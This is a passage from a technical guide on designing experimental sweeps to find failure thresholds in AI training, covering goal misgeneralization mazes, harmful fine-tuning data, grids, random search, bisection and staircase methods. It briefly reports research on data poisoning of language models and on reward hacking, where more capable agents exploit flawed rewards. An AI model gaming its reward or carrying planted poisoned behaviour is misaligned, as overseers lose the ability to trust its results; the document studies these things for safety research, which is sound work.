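The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues allows an agent with the wrong goal whenever α ≤ ε, where ε is the shortfall in average score that training tolerates. It also gives a minimum for how much such an agent loses after training. Suppose a share β of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, and the agent loses more than C on each of them. Then, with V for the average score in deployment,

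V(proxy agent) < V(best agent) − βC

When α and ε are both 0.02, β is 1 and C is 0.5, the agent loses at most 0.02 in training and more than 0.5 in deployment.

Whether training produces such an agent depends on the training method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left out of the theorem. In their Cheese on a Dish experiment, the agent's input contained the position of the cheese once and the position of the dish six times, which made the dish easier to learn about. When they included the dish only once, even standard training was fairly robust at small values of α. With more copies, it became much more prone to failure. The extra copies changed neither the rewards nor the best possible score, so the theorem's condition stayed the same. But they did change the agent's behaviour, so the 1% threshold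 is specific to an input with six copies.

The threshold can also exceed ε. If the proxy agent loses c on each distinguishing level, its average loss in training is αc, which stays acceptable until α reaches ε/c. With ε at 0.02, that limit on α is 2% if the agent loses the whole score on those levels, but 10% if it loses a fifth of it.

The theorem still helps somewhat in designing a sweep. A logarithmic scale is the natural choice because the size of ε is unknown. The theorem also suggests that the threshold should fall with longer training, because a longer run usually gets closer to the best possible score.

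### When a linear or logit scale is better

The scale hardly matters over a narrow range. Five values from 40% to 60% are 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60% if evenly spaced, and 40, 44, 49, 54 and 60% if spaced by equal ratios. The linear scale is better here because it is easier to read.

A logarithmic scale over a wide range can leave a large gap at the top. Seven values with equal ratios from 1% to 100% are roughly 1, 2, 5, 10, 22, 46 and 100%. Wang and colleagues needed 75% incorrect code before GPT-4o became mildly misaligned, a level that falls in the gap between the last two values. A linear grid would suit that case much better, but it would be poor for data that does harm at 2%.

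A *logit* scale covers both ends. It uses the logarithm of the odds:

logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x))

For small x, the logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), is almost the same as ln x, so the scale is nearly logarithmic. Near 100% it is nearly logarithmic in the remainder, 1 − x, and around 50% it is nearly linear. Seven equally spaced values on this scale from 0.1% to 99.9% are about 0.1, 1, 9, 50, 91, 99 and 99.9%.

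Researchers need to test high proportions as well as low ones when a mixture can go wrong in both directions. In Keys and Chests, agents trained only on distinguishing levels did badly on ordinary ones because they had never seen a level with few keys and many chests. There must be a second transition between 10% and 100% distinguishing levels, but the sweep included no values in that range. Runs at 50, 91 and 99% would have narrowed it down. They would add less in the two cheese games, where agents trained only on distinguishing levels also did well on ordinary ones.

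### Where the range should end

A range needs at least one value where training clearly fails and one where it clearly succeeds. The CoinRun experiment that found 2% randomly placed coins sufficient included no positive share below 2%, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, so the threshold could be anywhere between 0% and 2%. That interval is narrow on a linear scale, but it includes both 1% and 0.001%, and in the second case a developer would have to search a thousand times more levels to find a useful one. Runs at 0.2% and 0.02% would have been far more informative than further runs above 2%.

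A logarithmic scale cannot include zero because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Zero is still worth testing as a baseline, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues plotted it beyond a break in the axis.

The lowest useful positive value depends on the amount of data. In a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples, the smallest possible positive share is one example, or 0.017%. In the mazes, parallel copies of the game ran for 128 steps at a time. If each copy received a new level every time, a run of 200 million steps across all copies involved about 1.6 million levels. At the lowest positive α, about 16 of these were distinguishing, and that number would typically vary by about 4 by chance. At a tenth of that share, about one run in five would contain no distinguishing levels and would effectively be a run at 0%.

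The upper baseline, agents trained at 100%, also showed what score was realistic. Some of the maze test levels were impossible because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so even a perfect agent could not get full marks. Impossible levels also make α slightly inaccurate. In Cheese in the Corner, about 7% of the levels from the distinguishing program were impossible and the agent could learn nothing from them, so a nominal 10% was really about 9.3%. An error like this is harmless on a logarithmic scale because it shifts every point by the same small distance.

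### Share or count

Most of these sweeps vary a share, but the failure may depend on a count. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad documents in a model's training data, and found that the number of bad documents mattered more than their share.

If a threshold depends on the count, expressing it as a percentage is valid for only one data set size. Suppose an agent needs 300 distinguishing levels to learn the right goal. That is 5% of 6,000 levels but only 0.5% of 60,000. A developer who found the 5% threshold in a small experiment and applied it to a large one would collect ten times as many levels as necessary. The error is more dangerous with harmful data, because a percentage that was safe in a small data set could be well past the threshold in a large one.

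Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents in Cheese on a Dish for longer, which raises the number of distinguishing levels they see without changing the share. At 0.1% distinguishing levels, standard training gradually stopped failing as it continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, extra training had diminishing returns. Even with 1.5 billion steps, standard training did not match what most of the adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

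These results don't establish whether the share of distinguishing levels matters independently of their number. On the same assumption of one new level every 128 steps, a run of 200 million steps at 0.1% includes about 1,600 distinguishing levels, which was not quite enough. A run of 1.5 billion steps at 0.01% includes only about 1,200, so it would also be expected to fail if only the number mattered.

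A better test would compare runs with equal counts and different shares. For example, 1 billion steps at 0.1% and 200 million steps at 0.5% each include about 7,800 distinguishing levels. If the failure rates matched, the count would be the better control variable. Different failure rates would be harder to interpret, because the longer run also includes five times as much training on ordinary levels.

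Fine-tuning has a version of this problem. Replacing good examples with bad ones keeps the data set the same size but leaves fewer good examples, while adding bad examples to a fixed set of good ones makes training longer. The two designs can give different thresholds, so anyone reporting a threshold should mention which design they used.

### How often or how far

Coverage has more than one dimension. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin was in a random place. Shah and colleagues varied how far it could be from its usual place, and found that training with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Langosco's 2% is a share of levels and Shah's 20% is a distance, so they don't estimate the same threshold.

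Langosco and colleagues tried the second approach in a maze, with cheese placed randomly inside a region at the top-right corner. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner had already stopped being reliable. Evidently a small spread that works in one game may not work in another.

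Abdel Sadek and colleagues combined the two dimensions in Cheese in the Corner by fixing the share of distinguishing levels at 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 or 1% and varying the size of the region in which those levels could have cheese. Standard training did badly at every size. It needs a share of about 10% even when the region is the whole maze, the largest size tested, so every run was likely to fail and we can't conclude that size doesn't matter. A sweep along one axis can find a threshold only if the other settings allow both outcomes, so it makes sense to test the two ends of the range before filling in the middle.

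### Capability as the axis

A different kind of sweep keeps the training task fixed and varies how capable the agent is. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) did this for *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward, unlike goal misgeneralization, where the reward is correct. In four environments with flawed rewards, the study varied the size of the model, how finely the agent could control its actions, and the noise in its observations.

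More capable agents typically earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward fell sharply past a certain capability, as the agent switched to a qualitatively different behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these cases phase transitions and warn that they make AI systems harder to monitor. A developer who tested only weaker agents could see a gradual trend and no sign of the later drop.

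Capability is an awkward control variable. Model size, control and noise have no common unit, so nobody can say whether a threshold in one corresponds to a threshold in another. Size at least has a natural logarithmic scale, but researchers who start from published models can test only the sizes that exist. Llama 3.1, for example, has 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters. If the 8-billion model doesn't show a behaviour and the 70-billion model does, the threshold lies somewhere in a range that spans almost a factor of nine, and researchers can't narrow that range within the same family.

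### Training time

Training time takes the least compute to sweep, because checkpoints saved during a single run can supply every point on the axis. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended standard training to 1.5 billion steps, they tested the agents every 100 million steps. Training a separate run to each of those 15 points would have required 12 billion steps per seed, eight times as many.

Measuring several checkpoints from each run saves training, but those checkpoints share the same initial weights and early training. If a run learns the wrong goal early, all its later checkpoints may show the effect. Fifteen checkpoints from each of three seeds give 45 measurements but only three independent runs. The measurements can show quite precisely when each of those three agents changed, but they provide much less information about when a fourth would. Treating all 45 as separate runs would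 make the threshold look far more certain than it is.

A checkpoint can also differ from the end of a shorter run. Many training schedules lower the *learning rate*, which sets how much the model's weights change at each step, as training proceeds. Halfway through such a schedule the rate is still high, whereas a run planned to be half as long would have finished lowering it by then. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a constant learning rate, so their checkpoints are a fair substitute for shorter runs of standard training. With a falling rate, it would be worth training one or two short runs in full to see whether their results match those from the checkpoints.

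### Learning rate and number of steps

The learning rate can also determine whether a sweep over training time finds anything. Researchers often assume that a rate ten times lower needs about ten times as many steps. If so, they could leave the rate at its default and vary only the number of steps.

Experiments from 2026, mostly on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, contradict this. The researchers began with models that behaved as desired on one set of prompts and undesirably on another. They trained the models further on the first set only, and checked whether the undesired behaviour on the second set disappeared. In some cases a high learning rate removed it in S steps, while a rate N times lower (with N between 6 and 30) had not removed it after 6 × N × S steps, and in some settings not even after 50 × N × S. These gaps are larger than the differences between repeat runs.

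Suppose the transition takes 100 steps at the high rate, and the default rate is ten times lower. Under the simple assumption, the transition would come at about 1,000 steps at the default rate. A cautious researcher might continue to 5,000, see no change, and report that the behaviour survives further training. On these results, the transition could lie beyond 6,000 steps or might never come at that rate.

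Repeating a few of the runs at about ten times the default learning rate tests whether the sweep needs both learning rate and number of steps as axes. It needs both if the transition appears at the higher rate and not at the default. A single axis for the product of the two is not a reliable substitute, because runs with the same product can end differently.

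## Grids and random draws

After choosing the axes and their ranges, a researcher must decide which configurations to run. The simplest designs fix every configuration before training begins. A *grid* takes a few values of each setting and tests every combination. *Random search* draws a fresh value of every setting for each run. Random search is usually better for tuning, but a grid is better for locating a threshold along a single known axis.

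### The argument for random search

A grid with k values of each of d settings needs k^d runs, so n runs allow only n^(1/d) values per setting. With six settings, 60 runs allow just under two values each, since even a grid with only a high and a low value of each setting needs 64 runs. A sweep of 60 randomly drawn configurations tests 60 different values of every setting.

The choice between a grid and random draws matters most when only a few of the settings affect the result, as Bergstra and Bengio (2012) pointed out in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*. Suppose the result depends on two settings but is almost entirely a function of the first. Nine random runs test nine values of the first setting, while a three-by-three grid tests only three, repeating each three times with changes to the second setting that barely affect the result.

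Bergstra and Bengio compared random and grid search on small neural networks with seven settings, using eight image-classification data sets. Random searches of 8 runs matched or beat grid searches that averaged 100 runs. A statistical analysis of the results suggested that between one and four settings mattered on each data set. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings varied, so nobody could have designed a good small grid in advance. On a harder problem with up to 32 settings, 128 random runs found a worse model than an expert's mix of grid and manual search on three of the eight data sets, and a better model on one.

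All of these searches were for the best configuration, which a single lucky run can find. With 60 random runs, the chance that at least one is among the best 5% of configurations is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, however many settings there are. Bracketing a threshold, by contrast, requires two runs that are close together on the control variable and similar in every other setting that matters.

Dick and Lonsway (2026), in *ExaTune*, argue that ordinary searches can't detect the boundaries where performance collapses. They tested every point on large grids for classical models such as random forests, up to 112,320 configurations per grid. Searches limited to 100 runs came within about 0.002 of the best score on average, but they tested only 0.09% to 2.1% of each grid. Their conclusion is plausible for methods that concentrate on good configurations, but less convincing for random search, which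 samples bad regions in proportion to their size. Even with low coverage, a researcher can locate a boundary fairly accurately by interpolating between runs if the boundary is reasonably smooth.

### The bracket on one axis

On a single axis, the comparison is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that every run below the threshold θ passes and every run above it fails, and measure distances as fractions of the range. An even grid of n values that includes both ends has a bracket of

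1/(n − 1)

For random draws, consider the distance from θ up to the next tested value. The chance that none of the n runs falls within a distance t above θ is (1 − t)^n, and integrating this over t gives an average distance of about 1/(n + 1). The distance down to the nearest value below θ has the same average, so the expected bracket is about

2/(n + 1)

The exact figure is slightly smaller, but the difference is negligible unless θ is close to one end of the range.

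With 10 runs, the bracket averages 18% of the range for random draws and is 11% for the grid. With 60 runs, the figures are 3.3% and 1.7%. Random placement roughly doubles the bracket because it leaves unequal gaps, and the threshold is more likely to be in a long gap than in a short one. The bracket is therefore longer on average than the mean gap, which is 1/(n + 1) of the range for n random draws.

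Random draws can also leave a wide bracket by chance. If the threshold is in the middle of the range, 10 random runs have a 15% chance of leaving a bracket wider than 30% of the range, while the grid's bracket is always 11%.

A researcher who knows which setting matters should put an even grid on it. Random search is safer for a researcher who doesn't know. Sixty random runs over six settings narrow the threshold to about 3.3% of the range of whichever setting controls the failure, provided the other five have no effect. A grid with two values per setting would show only that the threshold is between those two values.

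### Spreading the points more evenly

Random draws can cluster in some regions and leave others empty. If a researcher divides a two-setting search space into quarters and makes four random draws, the chance that every quarter gets a draw is only 9%, according to a formula in Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*. *Space-filling designs* are meant to avoid such gaps without limiting each setting to a few values, as a grid does.

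One of them is the *Latin hypercube*. To make one with n runs:

1. Divide the range of each setting into n equal intervals.
2. Put the intervals in a random order, separately for each setting.
3. For run number k, take the k-th interval in each setting's order and draw a random value inside it.

Every interval of every setting then contains exactly one run. For a sharp threshold away from the ends, the expected bracket works out at 7/(6n), which is much closer to the grid's than to that of random draws:

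| Design | Average bracket, 10 runs | Average bracket, 60 runs | Widest possible bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even grid on one axis | 11% | 1.7% | Same as average |
| Latin hypercube | 12% | 1.9% | 2/n |
| Random draws | 18% | 3.3% | Almost the whole range |

The Latin hypercube spreads the runs evenly across the range of every setting at once, so it gives the same protection as random search, and its brackets are about 40% narrower. However, it guarantees an even spread only for each setting separately. In an extreme case, two settings could receive the same order, so that the share of harmful data and the learning rate rise together from run to run, and the researcher could not tell which of them caused the failures. An exact match is very unlikely with many runs, but a small design can easily have a noticeable correlation. Checking for one and redrawing is quick.

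A *Sobol sequence* also spreads points over combinations of settings. It calculates each point from the binary digits of the run's number. On one axis it starts at 1/2, then moves to 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, so each new point goes into a remaining gap. Each setting has its own version of the sequence, and good versions also keep the combinations even. Researchers usually randomize the digits, which is called scrambling, to avoid using the same points every time. As Franceschi and colleagues note, a researcher can extend a Sobol sequence or a set of random draws by adding points, while a grid or a Latin hypercube may need a new set of points when the number of runs changes.

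The evidence that these designs beat random draws is mixed. Bergstra and Bengio simulated searches for a hidden target that filled 1% of a space with three or five dimensions. Latin hypercubes found it no more often than random draws did. Sobol sequences did better by a few percentage points, mostly with 100 to 300 runs. Grids were sometimes the best at finding cube-shaped targets but did badly with long, thin ones, which correspond to the case where only some settings matter. But when Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues (2017) tuned language models and image classifiers in *Critical Hyper-Parameters*, evenly spread sequences found suitable settings with far fewer runs than random search.

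Both groups were looking for a good region, so neither result applies directly to thresholds. The Latin hypercube did poorly in the simulation, where the target depended on several settings at once. This doesn't contradict the table, which covers a threshold in only one setting. Bergstra and Bengio expect evenly spread sequences and random draws to perform similarly when there are many settings and few runs.

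### How projection smears a threshold

Every bracket calculated so far assumes that a single setting decides the outcome. If the threshold in one setting depends on another, plotting the results against only one setting can be badly misleading.

In an invented example, x is the percentage of harmful data, from 0 to 100, and z is the learning rate as a multiple of its default, from 1 to 4. A run nearly always fails if xz is above 80 and nearly always passes if xz is below 80. The threshold is therefore very sharp at each learning rate, but it falls from 80% harmful data at the default rate to 40% at twice the default and 20% at four times the default.

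Now suppose that a researcher draws x uniformly and z log-uniformly, and plots the failures against x alone. A run with x% harmful data fails if its learning rate is above 80/x, so for x between 20 and 80 the plotted failure rate is

p(x) = 1 − ln(80/x)/ln 4

| Harmful data | Failures at default rate | At twice the default | At four times the default | All random runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
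| 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 29% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column looks like a gradual transition, with the failure rate rising from 10% at 23% harmful data to 90% at 70%. The failure rate reaches 50% at 40% harmful data, but this is the right threshold only for a learning rate of twice the default. A developer who trained at four times the default and kept harmful data well below 40% could still have every run fail.

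Seed variance can produce a plot that looks the same. Repeating a few configurations from the middle of the apparent transition with new seeds is one way to tell the two causes apart. If a configuration keeps giving the same outcome, most of the spread probably comes from the other settings.

### Recovering the boundary

The runs in the example still contain the information about the boundary, because the researcher knows each run's learning rate. A logistic regression with an *interaction term* can extract it. The regression models the log odds of failure as

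ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bx + cz + dxz

where dxz is the interaction term. The failure rate is 50% where the right-hand side is zero, which gives a separate threshold for each learning rate:

θ(z) = −(a + cz)/(b + dz)

The scale of the transition at that learning rate is s = 1/(b + dz). If the log odds in the example are exactly xz − 80, then a = −80, d = 1, and b = c = 0. This gives θ = 80/z and s = 1/z, so the failure rate at the default learning rate rises from 10% to 90% within about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 47 in the projected plot.

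Leaving out the interaction term forces the boundary to be a straight line. A line with the correct thresholds at both ends of the learning-rate range, 80% and 20%, would put the threshold at 60% for twice the default rate, when it is really 40%. The interaction term is necessary only because the regression uses x and z rather than their logarithms. With ln x and ln z, the boundary is the straight line ln x + ln z = ln 80, and a model without an interaction term fits well. So even when d is close to zero, the threshold still changes with the learning rate if c is not zero.

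If the transition is sharp, only one or two of the 60 runs in the example would fall inside it, so the failing runs may well separate perfectly from the passing ones. Ordinary logistic regression then has no finite solution, because a steeper curve always fits better. Adding a penalty for large coefficients solves this. The boundary's position is still fairly well determined, since it has to pass between the two groups, but the data give only an upper limit on the transition width.

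Bergstra and Bengio suggest a design that reduces the need for a regression. To study one setting, the researcher draws one set of random values for the others and reuses it at every value of the setting under study. For example, 60 runs could cover ten shares of harmful data, from 5% to 95%, at the same six learning rates. Each learning rate then has its own bracket around the threshold, 10 percentage points wide. If the six rates included the default, its double and its quadruple, and their brackets were 75–85%, 35–45% and 15–25%, the shift in the threshold would be obvious without a regression. The drawback is that the runs test only ten values of the control variable instead of 60. That seems acceptable when one setting is clearly the control variable and the others matter only because they might shift the threshold.

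### How strongly settings interact

The damage from smearing depends on how much real settings interact. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) mapped two settings for agents that learn to reach goals from recorded behaviour. They varied the learning rate from 10^−6 to 10^−2 on a logarithmic scale, and a "temperature" from 0 to 30 that sets how strongly the agent favours the recorded actions it rates highest. For each of four algorithms on four tasks, they trained 64 configurations from a scrambled Sobol sequence with five seeds each, which took about 10,000 GPU hours in total. The study measured task success, so its failures are of capability rather than alignment.

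The learning rate mattered far more than the temperature. In linear fits on log scales, it explained 87% of the variance in success for one algorithm in a task with a robot arm and a cube, and 27% for another in a large maze. The temperature never explained more than 7%. A researcher who did not know which setting mattered would have benefited from a Sobol design, which would have covered 64 learning rates instead of the eight in an eight-by-eight grid.

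These figures don't show how strongly the two settings interact, because the fits used one setting at a time. The unexplained variance could come from an interaction, noise, or a curved response, such as success that peaks at a middling learning rate. Töpperwien and colleagues do describe one algorithm as sensitive to the combination of the two settings in the medium-sized maze. Only two of its 64 configurations (3%) came within 10% of its best success rate, compared with 59% and 66% for two other algorithms. The sweep could trace the edge of the good region reasonably well for the other two algorithms, but two configurations are too few to show much about the shape of the first algorithm's good region.

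Dick and Lonsway define the *interaction strength* of two settings as the fraction of the variance that they explain together, minus the fractions that each explains alone. In the invented example, the share of harmful data alone explains about 60%, the learning rate alone 12%, and the interaction the remaining 28%. The interaction is this strong even though the boundary needs no interaction term on logarithmic scales. With a pass-or-fail outcome, any slanted boundary counts as an interaction, because the learning rate then matters only for some shares of harmful data. For scattered configurations, researchers often use functional ANOVA, which *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) describes. This method fits a statistical model, such as a random forest, to the runs and divides the model's variance between single settings and their combinations.

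The maps also depended on the training procedure. Töpperwien and colleagues divided training into four phases and started every configuration in each new phase from the best configuration's checkpoint in the previous one. When they trained two of the algorithms without these restarts in the medium-sized maze, the share of configurations with at least 25% success fell from 81% to 42% for one and from 91% to 66% for the other. A bad setting does less harm to an agent that has already learned something, so a boundary found with restarts doesn't apply to runs without them.

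### What fixed designs do well

No run in a fixed design depends on another run's result, so a researcher with enough machines can train them all at once and finish sixty day-long runs in one day. The researcher also knows in advance how much computation the sweep will need. Bergstra and Bengio list further advantages of random draws. The researcher can stop at any time and still have a valid random sample, or add runs if more machines become available. A crashed run does little harm, whereas a missing point on an even grid doubles the gap there.

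A fixed design covers the whole range, so the same runs can also be used to study several outcomes, such as deception and discrimination, whose thresholds may differ. A researcher can also change the judge or the cutoff later, whereas runs concentrated around one threshold may be far from the new threshold after such a change.

A fixed design can also reveal more than one transition. In the Keys and Chests maze game, agents failed when too few levels were distinguishing and also when all of them were. An even grid always puts at least one run in a failing region that is wider than its spacing, but n random draws can all miss a region covering a fraction w of the range, with probability (1 − w)^n. For example, 20 random draws have a 12% chance of missing a region that covers a tenth of the range, which an even grid of 20 values would always hit.

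Covering the whole range is wasteful if there is only one sharp threshold, because only two of the grid's 20 runs would bracket it.

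## Adaptive searches along one axis

A researcher can avoid most of that waste by choosing each run after seeing the results of the earlier ones. Statisticians call this an *adaptive* design. The savings are very large when the threshold is sharp and smaller when the runs are noisy. An adaptive search can fail badly if the response curve crosses the chosen level more than once.

### Bisection

In the maze games, the share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, or four orders of magnitude. Suppose training fails at the bottom of this range and succeeds at the top, and the researcher wants a bracket no wider than a tenth of an order of magnitude, so that its upper end is at most 1.26 times its lower end. A logarithmic grid with that spacing has 41 values.

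*Bisection* needs six runs. The researcher trains at the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale, keeps the half that must contain the threshold, and repeats. Six halvings shrink the bracket by a factor of 64, more than the required 40. If the threshold is at 2%, the runs are at 0.1, 1, 3.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 2.05%, and the final bracket is 1.8% to 2.05%. The comparison slightly favors bisection because it assumes the outcomes at the two ends of the range are already known. Testing them brings the total to eight runs.

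All this assumes that every run gives the correct result. But a run can pass on the failing side of the threshold, or fail on the passing side, because of its seed. If each run has a 20% chance of such an error, all six results will be correct only 26% of the time (0.8^6).

An early error distorts the result most. If the first run passes by chance at 0.1%, bisection never tests a higher value again and ends with a bracket just below 0.1%, twenty times too low. All five later runs will probably fail, which is a warning sign. Without noise, and with a threshold equally likely to be anywhere on the logarithmic scale, the last five results would all move the bracket toward the first tested value in only one of 32 searches. A researcher who sees this pattern should repeat the first run with a new seed.

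A more thorough remedy is to train five seeds at each of the six steps and follow the majority, which takes 30 runs. The majority is right 94% of the time, so all six steps are right about 70% of the time. Stopping each vote once three seeds agree gives the same answers with about 22 runs on average, but then the five seeds can't all train at once.

The constant 20% is a simplification, because runs close to the threshold are more likely to give the wrong result. Suppose the response curve is logistic in ln x, with θ at 2% and s at 0.5. The six runs listed above would then be right with probabilities of about 99.8, 80, 71, 56, 58 and 51%. The chance that all six are right is about 10%, but errors are most likely in the last three runs, which are little better than coin flips, and by then they can't move the estimate far. On this curve the failure rate needs a factor of nine to fall from 90%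 to 10%, so there is little point in bisecting until the ends of the bracket differ by only 15%.

### Staircases

Researchers who tested explosives and human senses had the same problem in the 1940s, and one result was the *staircase*, or up-and-down method, which Dixon and Mood published in 1948. Oron (2007), in *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem*, reviews its theory and its many variants. For a sweep over harmful data, the original rule works like this:

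1. Choose evenly spaced levels and train one run at any of them.
2. If the run fails, train the next one a level lower.
3. If it passes, train the next one a level higher.

A misleading run moves the staircase only one step in the wrong direction, and later runs tend to move it back. The staircase never comes to rest, but it spends most of its time near the 50% crossing. In the long run it must step up from any level x as often as it steps back down to it. If h is the step size, p(x) the failure rate and π(x) the share of runs at level x, then

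π(x)(1 − p(x)) = π(x + h) p(x + h)

This example uses the invented response curve with θ at 40% harmful data and s at 5, and steps of 5 percentage points. Solving the equation level by level puts 35% of the runs at 40% harmful data, 24% each at 35% and 45%, and 7% each at 30% and 50%. Oron cites a proof that the most visited level is never more than one step from the threshold.

With 5-point steps, a staircase that starts at zero needs eight runs to reach 40%. Larger steps get there sooner, but later runs scatter more widely around the threshold. A common compromise is to start with large steps and halve them at the first *reversal*, when a run's outcome differs from the one before. *Stochastic approximation* keeps shrinking the steps according to a schedule, but a poor schedule can slow the search considerably.

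At the end, the researcher can average the levels visited or fit a logistic curve to all the runs. Many users average only the levels where reversals occurred, which Oron finds generally inferior. Dixon and Mood recommended about 40 trials. Later users often used fewer than ten, and Oron warns that with small samples, failed experiments are "far from unlikely".

A developer who can tolerate only a 10% failure rate needs a different rule. One option is to step up only after k passes in a row at the same level, while still stepping down after any failure. This staircase settles around the point where k passes in a row have a probability of one half:

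(1 − p)^k = 1/2, so p = 1 − (1/2)^(1/k)

Requiring k passes in a row before each upward step targets a failure rate of 29% for k = 2, 21% for k = 3 and 9.4% for k = 7. Another option is to decide after every run but make the upward step random. After a pass, a researcher targeting 10% steps up with probability 1/9 and otherwise repeats the level. Oron found that requiring passes in a row converged faster and was more precise than other staircases with the same target, but it still uses many runs, since each upward step towards a 9.4% target takes at least seven.

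### Probabilistic bisection

A staircase chooses its next level from the last few outcomes and ignores everything before them. *Probabilistic bisection*, which Horstein proposed in 1963 for communication over noisy channels, uses them all. It keeps a probability distribution over the location of the threshold. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, set out the procedure. If q is the chance that a run points in the right direction, the steps are:

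1. Start with a distribution over the whole range, for example a uniform one.
2. Train a run at the median, the point with half the probability on each side.
3. Multiply the probability on the side the run points to by 2q, and on the other side by 2(1 − q).
4. Return to step 2.

The total stays at 1, because half of 2q plus half of 2(1 − q) is 1. If q is 1, the method is ordinary bisection.

Suppose q is 0.8 in the maze example, so the factors are 1.6 and 0.4. The distribution starts uniform on the logarithmic scale from 0.001% to 10%, and the true threshold is again 2%.

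The first run, at 0.1%, fails. The probability that the threshold is above 0.1% rises from 50% to 80%, and the median moves to 0.56%. The second run, at 0.56%, also fails, and the median moves to 1.65%. The third run, at 1.65%, passes by luck even though the threshold is at 2%, and the median moves back down to 0.84%.

| Threshold lies between | At the start | After failure at 0.1% | After failure at 0.56% | After pass at 1.65% |
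|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% and 0.1% | 50% | 20% | 8% | 13% |
| 0.1% and 0.56% | 19% | 30% | 12% | 19% |
| 0.56% and 1.65% | 12% | 19% | 30% | 48% |
| 1.65% and 10% | 20% | 31% | 50% | 20% |

Ordinary bisection would have ruled out everything above 1.65% after such a pass. Here that region keeps a probability of 20%. Two correct results in a row, failures at 0.84% and then 1.29%, bring the median back up to 1.73%.

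Testing at the median is a good choice in a precise sense. The uncertainty in a distribution can be measured by its *entropy*, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. As *Near-Optimal Target Learning With Stochastic Binary Signals* notes, the median is the best place to test for reducing entropy when errors are equally likely in both directions. A run there removes, on average,

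1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. This is 1 bit without noise but only 0.28 bits when q is 0.8. Narrowing the range by a factor of 40 takes 5.3 bits, or about 19 runs on average.

A guarantee takes more runs than an average. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, give a bound for a variant that tests only points on a grid. With m intervals, the chance that the final interval misses the threshold after n runs is at most

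m(1/2 + √(q(1 − q)))^n

For m = 40 and q = 0.8, this is 40 × 0.9^n, which falls below 5% at n = 64 runs. Majority voting would need 13 seeds at each of the six bisection steps, or 78 runs in total, to have a 95% chance of getting every step right.

### When the chance of a correct answer varies

Probabilistic bisection needs a value for q, and in a training sweep nobody knows it. It isn't constant either. On a logistic response curve, the chance that a run points the right way is

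q(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−|x − θ|/s))

which is 73% at a distance s from the threshold and falls to 50% at the threshold itself. The search heads straight for the region where its assumption is worst.

In the invented example, with θ at 40% and s at 5, a run at 41% harmful data points to the correct side of θ only 55% of the time. If the researcher has set q to 0.8, each run there shifts the odds between the two sides by a factor of 4. Three misleading runs in a row, which happen about 9% of the time, shift the odds by a factor of 64 towards the wrong side, when the correct factor is less than 2. The distribution then narrows around the wrong value. Setting q too low is safer but makes the search slow to use good evidence.

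Frazier and colleagues deal with this by repeating runs at one point until the evidence is strong enough. The researcher keeps a tally, adding 1 for each run that points up and subtracting 1 for each that points down, and stops after m runs if the tally is at least

√(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ))

in either direction. The direction of the tally is then right with probability at least 1 − γ/2, whatever the true q at that point, provided it is above one half. The researcher treats the result as a single answer and reweights the distribution with a q slightly below 1 − γ/2.

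The guarantee requires many runs. With γ = 0.4, which guarantees only 80% accuracy, the test needs at least six runs, and it stops at six only if they all agree. At a distance s from the threshold, it typically takes a few dozen. Frazier and colleagues prove that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of points tested, but the tests get longer as the points approach the threshold. Measured against the total number of runs n, the error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, the rate of stochastic approximation.

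Estimating q during the search takes less compute. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) uses a batch of replicates at each point to decide the direction and estimate how reliable it is. If five seeds split four to one, a simple estimate of q is 0.8. A three-to-two split gives 0.6 and should move the distribution much less. An estimate from five seeds is rough, though, and q may be below 1 even when all five agree.

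### Assuming a curve

Another way to handle a changing q is to assume a shape for the response curve, which then gives q at every distance from the threshold. Psychophysicists, who measure how perception depends on the strength of a stimulus, have done this for decades. In QUEST, a method by Watson and Pelli, the researcher fixes every parameter of the curve except the threshold. *Estimation of Olfactory Sensitivity Using a Bayesian Adaptive Method*, for instance, describes a smell test that used a fixed slope, fixed error rates, and a bell-shaped prior for the threshold. After each trial, QUEST multiplies the probability of each candidate threshold by the probability of the observed outcome under that threshold's curve. It then places the next trial at the current estimate of the threshold.

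Suppose s is 5 and the threshold is equally likely to be at 30, 40 or 50% harmful data. A run at 40% fails. The probability of a failure there is 88% if the threshold is at 30%, 50% if it is at 40%, and 12% if it is at 50%, so the three candidates now have probabilities of 59, 33 and 8%. Probabilistic bisection would multiply the probability of every candidate on one side of the tested point by the same factor, while this method reduces the probability of a candidate on the wrong side more if it is farther from that point. But if the real curve is much more gradual than the assumed one, the search becomes overconfident, as it does when q is too high.

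Kontsevich and Tyler's *Psi* method removes the need to fix s. It keeps a probability for every pair of values of θ and s, and chooses the next run as follows:

1. For each level that could come next, calculate the probability of a failure there, averaged over all the pairs.
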